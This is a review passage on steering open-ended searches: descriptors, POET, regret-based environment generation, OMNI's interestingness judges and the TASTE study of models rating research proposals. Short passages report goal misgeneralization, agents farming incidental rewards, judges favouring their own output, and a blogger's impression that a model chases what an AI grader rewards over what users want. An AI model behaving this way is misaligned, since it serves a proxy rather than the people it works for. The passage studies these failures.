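The choice between hand-picked and learned features also affects how we judge the results. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) used MAP-Elites to evolve synthetic sounds on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. One version used two hand-picked measures of how a sound's energy is distributed across frequencies. Another used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements along which the data vary most. Each version had five runs of 300,000 evaluations.

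The hand-picked descriptor filled 89 per cent of its grid, compared with 75 per cent for the learned one. But its sounds were much more alike, with an average difference between pairs of 0.148, against 0.512 for the learned descriptor. This measure favoured the learned descriptor, because the researchers calculated the differences from the same 96 acoustic features they had used to build it. When they placed the learned descriptor's sounds on the hand-picked grid, the sounds filled only about 23 per cent of the cells. Each descriptor looked better by its own standard, and no panel of listeners judged which collection was more varied. Jónsson and colleagues heard noticeable noise in the sounds from the hand-picked version.

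Retraining the learned descriptor during the run left the average difference almost unchanged, at 0.514, and reduced the share of filled cells to 44 per cent. But it kept the archive changing, partly because each update moved stored sounds into new cells, where they had to compete again. The quality score affected variety more. With retraining, scoring each sound against its nearest matches in a large collection, rather than against one fixed reference sound, raised the average difference to about 0.8. A designer who adjusts only the descriptor can miss how much the score is narrowing the results.

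### Descriptors based on human or model judgement

Some differences are easy to recognise but hard to measure, such as a difference in mood between two pictures. One method, Quality Diversity through Human Feedback, learns to measure them from people's comparisons. People look at three results and choose which of two is more like the third. A model then learns to arrange results so that the ones people judged similar are close together, and the search uses each result's position as its descriptor.

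The designer gets a measure of difference closer to what people notice, without having to define it. But the measure depends on who made the comparisons and what they saw. If the search later produces something unlike those examples, the model has to extrapolate to place it. The learned dimensions are also unlabelled, so the designer may find it hard to request more variety in mood but not in colour.

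Models trained for other purposes can replace fresh comparisons. Earlier systems used the categories of an image or sound classifier as cells, but Jónsson and colleagues point out that this can confine the search to things that fit existing categories. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* instead uses a vision model's full description of an image, a list of 2,560 numbers. This keeps far more detail but makes it hard to predict how much of the space the search can reach, and therefore how many cells to provide.

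Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback goes back to named features. A language model writes new versions of a text, and a language model also judges their quality and where they belong on a scale such as happy to sad. This gives the designer unusually direct control, because they can ask for stories with different endings in ordinary words. The drawback is that the program relies on a model's judgment instead of a measurement. If the model mistakes a sarcastic happy ending for a sincere one, the program stores the story in the wrong cell and may use it as a parent for more stories with the same fault.

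## Experiments with the environments the search is given

The environment distribution steers a search by determining which skills are useful. A descriptor can record jumping only if some robot jumps, and on flat ground a robot gains nothing by jumping. A mutation that improves jumping will spread there only by luck, or because it also helps with something else.

Skills can evolve even when they improve fitness only indirectly. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) put self-copying programs in environments where good decisions required information about the past. Programs in one population evolved such a skill, a way of counting their own steps.

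In domain randomization, the designer fixes the range of worlds in advance by listing the properties that can vary, such as the positions of walls, and the program draws worlds at random from that range throughout training. Other systems build new worlds as they run, in response to what the agents can do. Their designers still choose the encoding, which is the set of properties a world can have, and the rule for admitting new worlds, but the order in which worlds appear depends on the run.

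### Obstacle courses that grow harder

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains robots to cross them. A course can contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, and a few numbers describe it, such as the smallest and largest gap width. The robot scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

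POET starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network, then repeats four steps:

1. It mutates courses. A course may have offspring once its robot scores at least 200. The program makes up to 512 altered copies, for instance with gaps that are 0.4 units wider.
2. It filters the copies. A copy qualifies if the robot it inherits scores between 50 and 300 on it, so the course is neither too hard nor too easy. The program gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
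3. It trains each robot on its own course. The program tries many slightly altered versions of the robot's network and shifts the network toward those that score better.
4. It attempts transfers. From time to time, it tries the other robots on each course, both as they are and after one training step. If one of them beats the course's current robot, a copy takes over.

In the main experiment, POET kept 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room.

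To test whether this roundabout process was necessary, Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new robots directly on each. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. Many robots learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

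They also tried a hand-made curriculum. It began with flat ground and moved the obstacle settings one step closer to a target course each time the robot scored 200. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the two harder groups, which combined features such as very wide gaps and high stumps.

These comparisons show that POET can produce skills that more direct training misses, but not that it can produce a skill on request, because the researchers chose the targets from courses POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a preconceived target. The budgets also favoured POET somewhat, because the curriculum received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target. POET had spent many more on other branches, and nobody knew beforehand which branch would succeed.

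Transfers between courses were essential. One robot learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET then created a variant of its course with small stumps, and the robot kept stumbling there until it learned to stand up and jump after several hundred rounds of training. POET later moved this robot back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The robot that kept crouching reached only 309 with the same amount of training. All three runs with transfers solved courses in POET's hardest category, but none of the three runs without transfers did.

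Which courses the admission rule lets in also depends on the robots. In *Watts*, Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) reimplemented POET with a robot whose network always made the same choice in the same situation. On flat ground the robot soon scored above the upper limit, but on harder courses it struggled to reach the lower one. POET therefore stopped adding the difficult courses it normally would, even though the limits had not changed. Adding randomness to the robot's choices restored the usual behaviour.

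### When the range runs out

POET's encoding had fixed kinds of obstacle with maximum sizes, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network grows through NEAT, the algorithm from the original maze experiments, and can in theory describe any landscape.

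A landscape like this has no gap width or stump height to compare, so the program also needed a new descriptor for courses. Enhanced POET compares courses by how the robots rank on them. Suppose robots A, B and C finish in that order on one course, which gives them rank values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If they finish in the reverse order on a second course, the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A third course that looks quite different from the first but produces the same order is at distance 0 from it, so it doesn't count as new. On the original obstacles, this descriptor led to courses as varied and difficult as the hand-written one had, but it needed about 82 per cent more computation.

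The researchers also proposed a measure of continued progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets two conditions:

- When it first appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the robots produced so far in the run, including archived ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

The first condition rules out minor variations that existing robots can already handle, and the second rules out impossible courses.

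In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it kept rising through all 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Each curve summarises five runs. The two versions differed in their algorithms as well as their encodings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoding's effect. Still, the researchers think the old version ran out of obstacles, which is plausible. They expect Enhanced POET to run out eventually too, since this robot can physically cross only so many landscapes.

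The encoding therefore predictably affects how long a search can keep producing new challenges. ANNECS doesn't show which challenges those will be. Wang and colleagues say there is no way to know what a given run may find.

### Choosing worlds by regret

POET's thresholds measure difficulty by the robot's score alone. A low score may mean that the robot has a lot to learn, or that nobody could do better. Regret separates these cases by comparing the agent with the best possible performance in the same world:

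Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is a world, π is the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), π* is the best policy for that world, and U is the expected total reward. For example:

| World | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Maze with a long detour | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for making the agent fail would choose the sealed goal, from which the agent learns nothing, whereas one that maximises regret would choose the maze.

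In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used a second agent to estimate regret, because the best policy is usually unknown. In their system, PAIRED, a generator places walls on a grid and both agents look for the goal. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's. If neither agent can reach the goal, the generator gets no reward. As the first agent masters simple worlds, the generator has to find harder ones that the second agent can still solve.

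The researchers then tested the first agent in layouts designed by people. In Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained with a generator that only tried to lower the agent's score and 0 per cent for those trained in random worlds. In Maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. All three methods placed the same kinds of object on the same kind of grid, so the agents' performance depended heavily on which of the possible worlds they had trained in.

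Regret also comes with a guarantee. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the agent will be able to solve every solvable world in the range if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the generator can do better by changing only its own strategy. This would come close to controlling what an agent can do. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of regret.

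Many later systems drop the second agent and estimate regret from scores. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. One of them, MaxMC, uses the highest score recorded so far in a world. If the best possible score is 8 but the agent has never scored more than 2, this estimate can be close to 0 when the true regret is 6.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot. They found that the estimates tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training in worlds they had already mastered. The researchers proposed a simpler score, called learnability:

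p · (1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A world that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. Choosing worlds by this score produced agents that did better in their own worst worlds than agents from the regret-based methods. When Rutherford and colleagues calculated regret almost exactly, using only solvable worlds, it worked about as well as learnability. The fault was therefore in the estimates, at least in that test.

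A generator that seeks high regret can get stuck even when regret is measured exactly. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. A policy made for that world would always pick the right door, but an agent that has to guess succeeds half the time, however long it trains, so its regret stays at 0.5. Beukman, Coward and colleagues showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that a generator can end up offering only worlds like this, where regret can't be reduced, even though the agent could still improve in others. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives this as one reason to prefer learnability, but a guess between two doors also gets the highest possible learnability score, 0.25, and keeps it indefinitely.

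### Worlds written by language models

Wall positions and ground heights are only a small part of what a world could contain. Newer systems have a language model write the world as a computer program, so the rules can change too, as in AC/DC's generated tasks and OMNI-EPIC's generated worlds.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) measures how changing the generator of training worlds affects the agents. Its system, DiCode, trains an agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight their way down through a dungeon. A language model receives a description of an earlier training world and data on the agent's performance, then describes a new world and writes the code for it. The new world might give the agent better starting equipment, weaken the monsters or set a different goal. A fifth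 of the training always takes place in the ordinary game, so DiCode does have a fixed target, and only the intermediate training worlds are open-ended.

DiCode's agents earned an average score of 48.55 in unseen versions of the game, against 41.59 for the best alternative, which used no generated worlds. The researchers then changed one part of the generator at a time:

| Version | Average score |
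|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Earlier worlds chosen at random as starting points | 46.44 |
| Medium-sized language model | 45.88 |
| Small language model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses the goal but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the earlier world nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

The full system had eight runs and the others five each, with standard errors below 0.8, so the larger differences are unlikely to be noise. A large language model that wrote worlds without any information about the agent did no better than no generator. Most of the benefit depended on being able to reshape the world and getting feedback about the agent.

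A small change in how the generator picks its starting worlds can remove an ability almost entirely while barely affecting overall performance. Agents trained with the full system defeated two late-game enemies, the gnome warrior in 15 per cent of games and the gnome archer in 11 per cent. When the starting worlds were chosen at random, the average score fell by only about two points, but success against these enemies fell to 0.6 and 0.1 per cent.

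Even in the right generated world, agents tended to ignore its goal and collect the ordinary game's rewards for simple actions such as eating. Mitsides and colleagues had to add a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average score in the ordinary game.

Because DiCode's worlds all run on the game's existing engine, the language model can rearrange the game and change rules such as how much damage a weapon does, but it can't create entirely new mechanics. A world model, a neural network that learns to simulate an environment, might allow a wider range of worlds, but Mitsides and colleagues preferred the engine because a learned simulator can hallucinate events that break the rules. The engine also suits a designer who wants limits, because the agent's training can't change it.

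### Leaving environments out

A designer can reliably keep a class of environments out of a search by using an encoding that cannot express it. In some of POET's runs, Wang and colleagues allowed only one type of obstacle. If the allowed obstacles include gaps but not stumps, no sequence of mutations will produce a stump.

Leaving a class of environments out of the starting mix has much less effect if the system can recreate it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese was in the top-left corner. The researchers varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from zero to more than 10 per cent, then tested the mouse only in mazes of that kind.

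When training mazes were drawn at random from the mix, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless mazes with the cheese elsewhere made up about 10 per cent of the total. This is partly because going to the wrong place loses little reward on average when those mazes are rare. If cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in 1 per cent of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, and training may well stop before correcting so small a loss.

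Methods that favour high-regret mazes did better, because a mouse that runs to an empty corner scores far below what it could have, and the methods then present more mazes of that kind. When such mazes made up 1 per cent of the mix, all of these methods produced mice that went for the cheese. One of them, ACCEL, also makes random edits to mazes. When its edits could move the cheese away from the corner, the mouse learned the right goal even though the original mix contained no such mazes. The researchers wanted this outcome, but the same process could bring back a class of worlds that a designer had left out for safety.

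These methods can also fail when they estimate regret poorly. In a harder task with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random draws when it estimated regret from the best score so far. High scores were rare in the unusual mazes, so ACCEL underestimated their regret. With exact regret, it succeeded at every nonzero share of unusual mazes that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

The mouse that ran to the corner could still find its way through a maze, but it used that ability to pursue something else. In the terms used by Ecoffet and colleagues, the missing mazes changed the agent's incentives but left its skill intact. For a designer, such an agent could be worse than one that fails.

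It is doubtful that removing a class of environments keeps agents from gaining the matching ability, because skills learned in one environment can transfer to another. PAIRED's agents solved some hand-designed mazes although nobody had specified a maze during training. POET's robot learned to stand upright among stumps and then used the skill on flat ground. A designer who inspected only the flat course would have had no reason to expect the change. To keep a skill from one group of agents, the designer would have to block transfers from every environment where it can be learned, but POET's hardest courses depended on such transfers.

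An ability can stay absent for a long time when the worlds that lead to it are rare. Craftax agents trained without generated worlds never defeated the gnome warrior or archer in the tests, and the best method other than DiCode reached the gnomes' floor in only 9 per cent of games. That changed when DiCode supplied easier worlds along the way. A more direct test would remove one class of environment, repeat the search many times and count how often the matching ability still appeared. POET's runs with a single obstacle type came close, but the researchers used them to compare training methods on that obstacle, not to test robots on the obstacles left out.

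Experiments with digital organisms suggest that a designer may have to block many routes to keep a search from reaching a particular result. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* reports that complex logical functions evolved from simpler ones, provided that the environment rewarded the simpler ones too, but that no particular intermediate step was essential. In the main experiment, 23 lineages evolved the function EQU in 23 different ways, according to the 2014 Panda's Thumb blog post *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*. Removing the reward for one simpler function would therefore probably not have prevented EQU from evolving. Removing all of those rewards might have, but there would then have been little selection for the simpler functions either.

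## Experiments with models of what is interesting

An open-ended search can keep producing new results long after it has stopped producing worthwhile ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that gets stuck rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is slightly new, so a novelty score can reward it, and the agent can learn it, so a rule that favours learnable tasks won't exclude it. Designers add an interestingness model to filter out tasks that are new and learnable but not worthwhile.

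The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a formula for interest long before language models could judge anything. In his account, a learner stores its observations in compressed form and earns a reward for compression progress, the number of bits it saves by finding a better way to compress them:

reward = L(before) − L(after)

L is the length of the compressed record, measured before and after the learner improves its method, and the reward is the number of bits saved. Suppose a melody takes up 1,000 bits. If the learner notices that the second half repeats the first and shortens the record to 520 bits, its reward is 480. It gets no reward for random noise, because no method can shorten the record, or for a familiar melody, because the record is already short. But every saved bit counts the same regardless of subject, so the learner could keep getting small rewards from arrangements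 of silverware as long as each held some small regularity to learn.

Zhang and colleagues argue that every hand-written formula for what is interesting has a weakness of this kind. Their alternative is a language model trained on the enormous amount that people have written about what interests and bores them. Such a model may have learned a sense of what is interesting that nobody can write down as a formula.

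### From learning progress to sampling weights

OMNI trains an agent on many tasks and decides how often to practise each one:

1. From time to time, the program tests the agent on every task and compares its success rate s with the rate r of an agent that acts at random. The adjusted score is (s − r)/(1 − r), so an agent that succeeds 55 per cent of the time where random actions succeed 10 per cent of the time scores 0.5.
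2. It keeps a faster and a slower running average of this score. The gap between them is the agent's learning progress on the task. Before taking the difference, the program stretches the low scores with f(p) = 0.9p/(p + 0.1(1 − 2p)), which makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 count about 13 times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. It ignores the sign, so a skill that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.
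3. It takes the task the agent does best, labels it interesting, and asks a language model which of the other tasks are boring in comparison. It then does the same with the best task still unlabelled, until every task has a label.
4. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose that, based on learning progress, collecting five pieces of wood has a weight of 0.6 and making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.2. The agent would spend three-quarters of its practice on the wood task. If the model classifies that task as boring, its weight drops to 0.0006 and the agent spends 99.7 per cent of its practice on the pickaxe.

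Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. The first, Crafter, is a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The team chose 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which differed from these only in a number, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The second, BabyAI, is a grid of rooms with coloured objects, and each of its 1,364 tasks is a sequence of up to five instructions. The third, AI2-THOR, is a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The table gives medians over ten runs.

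| Tasks learned | All tasks equally likely | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time in the first two worlds and more than 60 per cent in the kitchen. On the interesting Crafter tasks, the average success rate was 10 per cent with equal sampling, 52 per cent with learning progress, and 78 per cent with learning progress and the language model together. The agents trained with the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, even though they hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs little extra skill to collect five.

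Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model with an oracle, a judge built to give the right answers. In nearly every comparison, their results did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the language model could identify the tasks the researchers called boring, but weaker evidence that it could tell what was interesting. The researchers made the boring tasks by a simple rule, and the three examples in the Crafter prompt illustrated the same rule: a player who can already collect wood gains nothing from collecting two or three pieces. The language model also helped, however, when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same task under another name.

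In the kitchen, nobody could list the tasks in advance, so OpenAI's model GPT-4 generated them. It received a list of what the agent did well and what it could not yet do, proposed three new tasks, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one case, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

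The kitchen experiment showed the largest gap between methods of the three, but that gap is the hardest to attribute to GPT-4's sense of what is interesting. The two rival methods practised random tasks, which could require up to ten steps in a row and were usually too hard. GPT-4 was told to choose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two criteria.

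### Steering in words

A designer controls a model of what is interesting mostly by writing its prompt. In the BabyAI experiment, GPT-4's prompt stated that the agent should learn as many interestingly different skills as possible. It included examples in which a task that only recombined mastered instructions was boring and a task with a new kind of action was interesting. The designer could change this definition of interesting by editing a few lines, whereas the designer of a descriptor would have to find a way to measure it.

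The factor of 0.001 is also a setting, and it makes boring tasks rare without excluding them. If the 15 interesting and 90 boring Crafter tasks otherwise had equal weights, the boring ones would make up about 60 of every 10,000 draws. Setting the factor to zero would exclude boring tasks, but then the agent would not practice a task that the model had wrongly labeled boring unless the label changed, which might never happen.

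GPT-4 could propose only tasks that were possible in the kitchen, because the agent had 13 actions and the room held a fixed list of objects. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes that restriction by having models write the code for the environments, so a new task can come with a new environment. The designer no longer has a firm limit on the possible tasks, and more depends on the model's judgment of what is worth building.

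The same idea works with pictures. ASAL, the system in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, runs simulated worlds, records videos of them, and has a vision-language model evaluate the videos. It works with five kinds of world, including flocks of simulated birds and the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. A designer can use ASAL to find a simulation that matches a description, to find one that keeps producing new images, or to map the variety a kind of world can produce.

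Only the first of these lets the designer specify the result, and it reintroduces an objective because the description fixes in advance what counts as success. In the other two, the designer writes no description and influences the outcome by choosing the world and the model. Two patterns count as different if the model represents them differently, even if a biologist would see nothing new in them.

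In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) use a second model to write the descriptions. The model proposes each new target based on what the simulation has produced so far, and the search then evolves the simulation toward it. In one version the simulation has to match only the newest target, while in the other it has to match the whole series in order, so the early targets continue to constrain what comes later. Baid and colleagues call the method "open-ended-like", which is fair because the search always has an objective but the objective keeps changing.

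Few experiments change one part of the judge and measure what the search then explores. OMNI's comparisons remove the judge completely, and they show that the judge shifts practice toward the tasks it favours. They don't show the effect of using a different model, since Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI only because they ran the BabyAI experiments later. DiCode, which writes training worlds for the game Craftax, did worse with a smaller language model, but that model designed and programmed the worlds, so we can't attribute the difference to its judgement of what is interesting. There is much better evidence on how changes to the judge affect its verdicts when no search is running.

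### Testing the judge

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

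For the test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had given scores at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. To estimate how well people would do, they compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferences 60 per cent of the time, and the worst matched them 41 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

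With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance and no other model was clearly better. The gap between people and models is also uncertain. Four proposals each appeared in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62 per cent and people scored about 70 per cent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. One of the study's authors replied that a model can use extra reasoning time in place of a discussion, but accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that each proposal had received only about ten minutes of human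 attention. The 77 per cent is therefore a modest standard, which makes the models' failure to reach it more significant.

The content of the models' prompts made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of five models agreed with the researchers.

| Guidance given to the model | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 46 | 40 | 46 | 58 |
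| The researchers' scoring guide | 60 | 51 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Examples of past judgments | 54 | 35 | 49 | 53 | 65 |
| Both | 59 | 41 | 53 | 54 | 66 |

The scoring guide helped every model at least slightly, but examples helped some models and hurt others. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that examples often led the models to use crude rules of thumb, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher had liked. A designer who adds examples of interesting tasks can't assume that the model will learn what the examples have in common.

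Details that should not matter can change the models' judgements. When both proposals answered the same question, the models dwelt on how well each proposal answered it in 42 per cent of their explanations, against the instructions in the scoring guide. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 percentage points on these pairs, of which there were only 18. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 31 to 47 per cent. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

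Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and, separately, which was more important. The novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no relation to the models' own overall preferences. The importance ratings correlated strongly with the models' overall preferences but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models could apparently recognise a quality that the researchers valued, yet gave it almost no weight in their overall preferences. A designer who uses a model as a judge might therefore get better results by asking only which option is more novel than by asking which is best, though nobody has tried this in a search.

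Zhang and colleagues expected OMNI to improve as language models did. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks.

Proposing good ideas seems similarly difficult. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches researchers went on to pursue. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated those whose ideas appeared in no human paper lowest. This is discouraging for open-ended search, which most needs good judgment about ideas people have not yet explored.

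### From research proposals to tasks in a search

Judging research proposals is like judging training tasks in some ways. In both cases, a model uses short descriptions and what is already known or mastered to predict what would be worth doing, and there is no correct answer to check the prediction against.

The tasks in OMNI were much easier to judge, though. Telling "collect five wood" from "make a stone pickaxe" takes common sense, while the TASTE proposals were all competently written and on specialised subjects. Mistakes also do less harm in OMNI. If the model wrongly labels a task interesting, the agent practises it until it stops improving, and then the learning-progress measure lowers the task's weight regardless of the model's judgement. A research group that picks the wrong proposal may lose months. TASTE therefore understates how well models judge simple games and is a closer guide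 to searches that produce research, where the candidates look more like its proposals. Neither OMNI nor TASTE tests experimental taste, a further skill that *TasteVal* (2026) measures against human experts.

In an open-ended search, one model often both writes the candidates and judges them. This raises a problem that TASTE could not show, because language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. The model could keep choosing ideas in its own style over better ones from a person or another model, and the archive would gradually fill with similar ideas.

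### Drifting toward what the judge overrates

A search that builds on whatever a judge approves may also build on the judge's mistakes. Suppose a generator proposes 100 tasks and 12 pass, of which 10 are interesting and 2 are dull tasks that the judge overrates, perhaps because they sound ambitious. The generator then makes variations on everything that passed. The judge rejects half of the variations on the interesting tasks because they are repetitive, but passes all the variations on the overrated tasks because they share the quality it overrates. The overrated tasks therefore double relative to the interesting ones in every round. Even if the judge gets no worse, their share of what passes rises from 17 per cent to 76 per cent after four rounds.

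The argument assumes that the judge mistakenly overrates similar tasks for similar reasons, and that good tasks run out faster than overrated ones. The first assumption is plausible given that the models in TASTE shared a bias toward proposals that closely answered the question. The second depends on the search. A generator that draws on many unrelated sources would drift more slowly than one that only modifies earlier successes.

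Zhang and colleagues expect this drift, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their example is a task generator trained to produce whatever the judge finds interesting. They did not measure any drift, and their Crafter experiment could not have revealed it, because its tasks came from a fixed list and could not change to suit the judge. Evidence from elsewhere is suggestive at best. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. This is an observation about a model working on users' requests, not a test.

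The usual reply is that the judge can change. Zhang and colleagues propose showing its verdicts to people as often as necessary and retraining it on their corrections. People would only have to recognise interesting tasks, without defining what makes them interesting, and the corrections could cover skills that were new to the original model. In the example above, somebody who reviewed the tasks after the second round would find that almost half were dull, and could retrain the judge to reject that kind.

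This would probably slow the drift, but it depends on people noticing the fault and agreeing about it. In the discussions behind TASTE, many disagreements came from different expectations about whether a technique would work, or from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, and more feedback would not settle those. Scoring and discussing the proposals was also slow, taking about 90 hours of researchers' time in total to produce the 92 pairs that were clear enough to use, or roughly an hour per pair. OMNI's judge had 1,128 tasks to sort in Crafter alone, and the program sorted them again each time it tested the agent.

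## Rerunning the same search to see how much is left to chance

A computer search gets its chance events, such as which gene mutates, from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. On most systems, two runs with the same settings and seed are identical. An experimenter can therefore change only the seed and see how much the results differ. In Chromaria, for example, the number of colours that never appeared varied a good deal between runs with the same required match. There is no general shortcut for predicting what a search will produce, so rerunning it is often the only way to find out how reliable a setting is.

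### Nineteen runs of one digital world

Taylor and Hallam (1998), in *Replaying the Tape*, ran 19 trials of an artificial-life system called Cosmos, each with a different random seed. In Cosmos, which resembles Tierra, self-copying programs live on a grid and must collect energy to carry out their instructions. Each run began with the same 64 programs and lasted 300,000 time steps. Whenever the population reached 800, the system killed a tenth of it, and programs with little energy were more likely to die.

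Some measures hardly varied between runs. In every run the population climbed to the ceiling and stayed at around 700 to 800, and programs died at similar ages. There was more variation in other measures, including the length of the programs, the time they took to copy themselves and the number of different types. Taylor and Hallam compared all 171 pairs of runs on each of these measures and estimated that an average run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. The estimate is rough, because so many tests will produce some false positives. At a stricter threshold, none of the differences in program length remained significant, but about half of those in diversity did.

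The runs looked much more alike when Taylor and Hallam compared the change in each measure between consecutive sample points instead of its level. Almost no pairs of runs then differed significantly. Their explanation is that evolution proceeded in much the same way every time, but small early differences accumulated until the runs were far apart.

They also worked out how many runs it takes to notice such variety. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, the chance that n reruns all match it is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 8, so they recommend nine runs, counting the original. Nine runs are enough to show that results vary, but too few to measure how often each result occurs. The PINSKY experiments used one or two runs per setting, well short of nine.

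### Dividing variation among chance, history and selection

When a designer moves a lever partway through a search, the results may depend on the new setting, on what the search did before, or on luck afterward. A design that Travisano and colleagues first used on bacteria in 1995 separates the three. Several populations evolve independently from one ancestor. The experimenter takes organisms from each, starts new populations from them in a new environment, and compares how they end up:

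- Selection is the average change that all the new populations share.
- Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder.
- History is the variation among populations with different founders.

Suppose two founders have trait values of 4 and 6. The first founder's three populations finish at 11, 12 and 13, and the second founder's at 15, 16 and 17. The overall average rises from 5 to 14, so selection accounts for a shift of 9. Populations with the same founder differ by up to 2 because of chance. The two groups' averages differ by 4 because of history.

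In the bacteria, 1,000 generations on a new sugar largely erased the differences in fitness that had built up over 2,000 generations on the old one. *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) found that digital organisms also adapted quickly to new environments, but that history mattered more when the old and new environments were similar.

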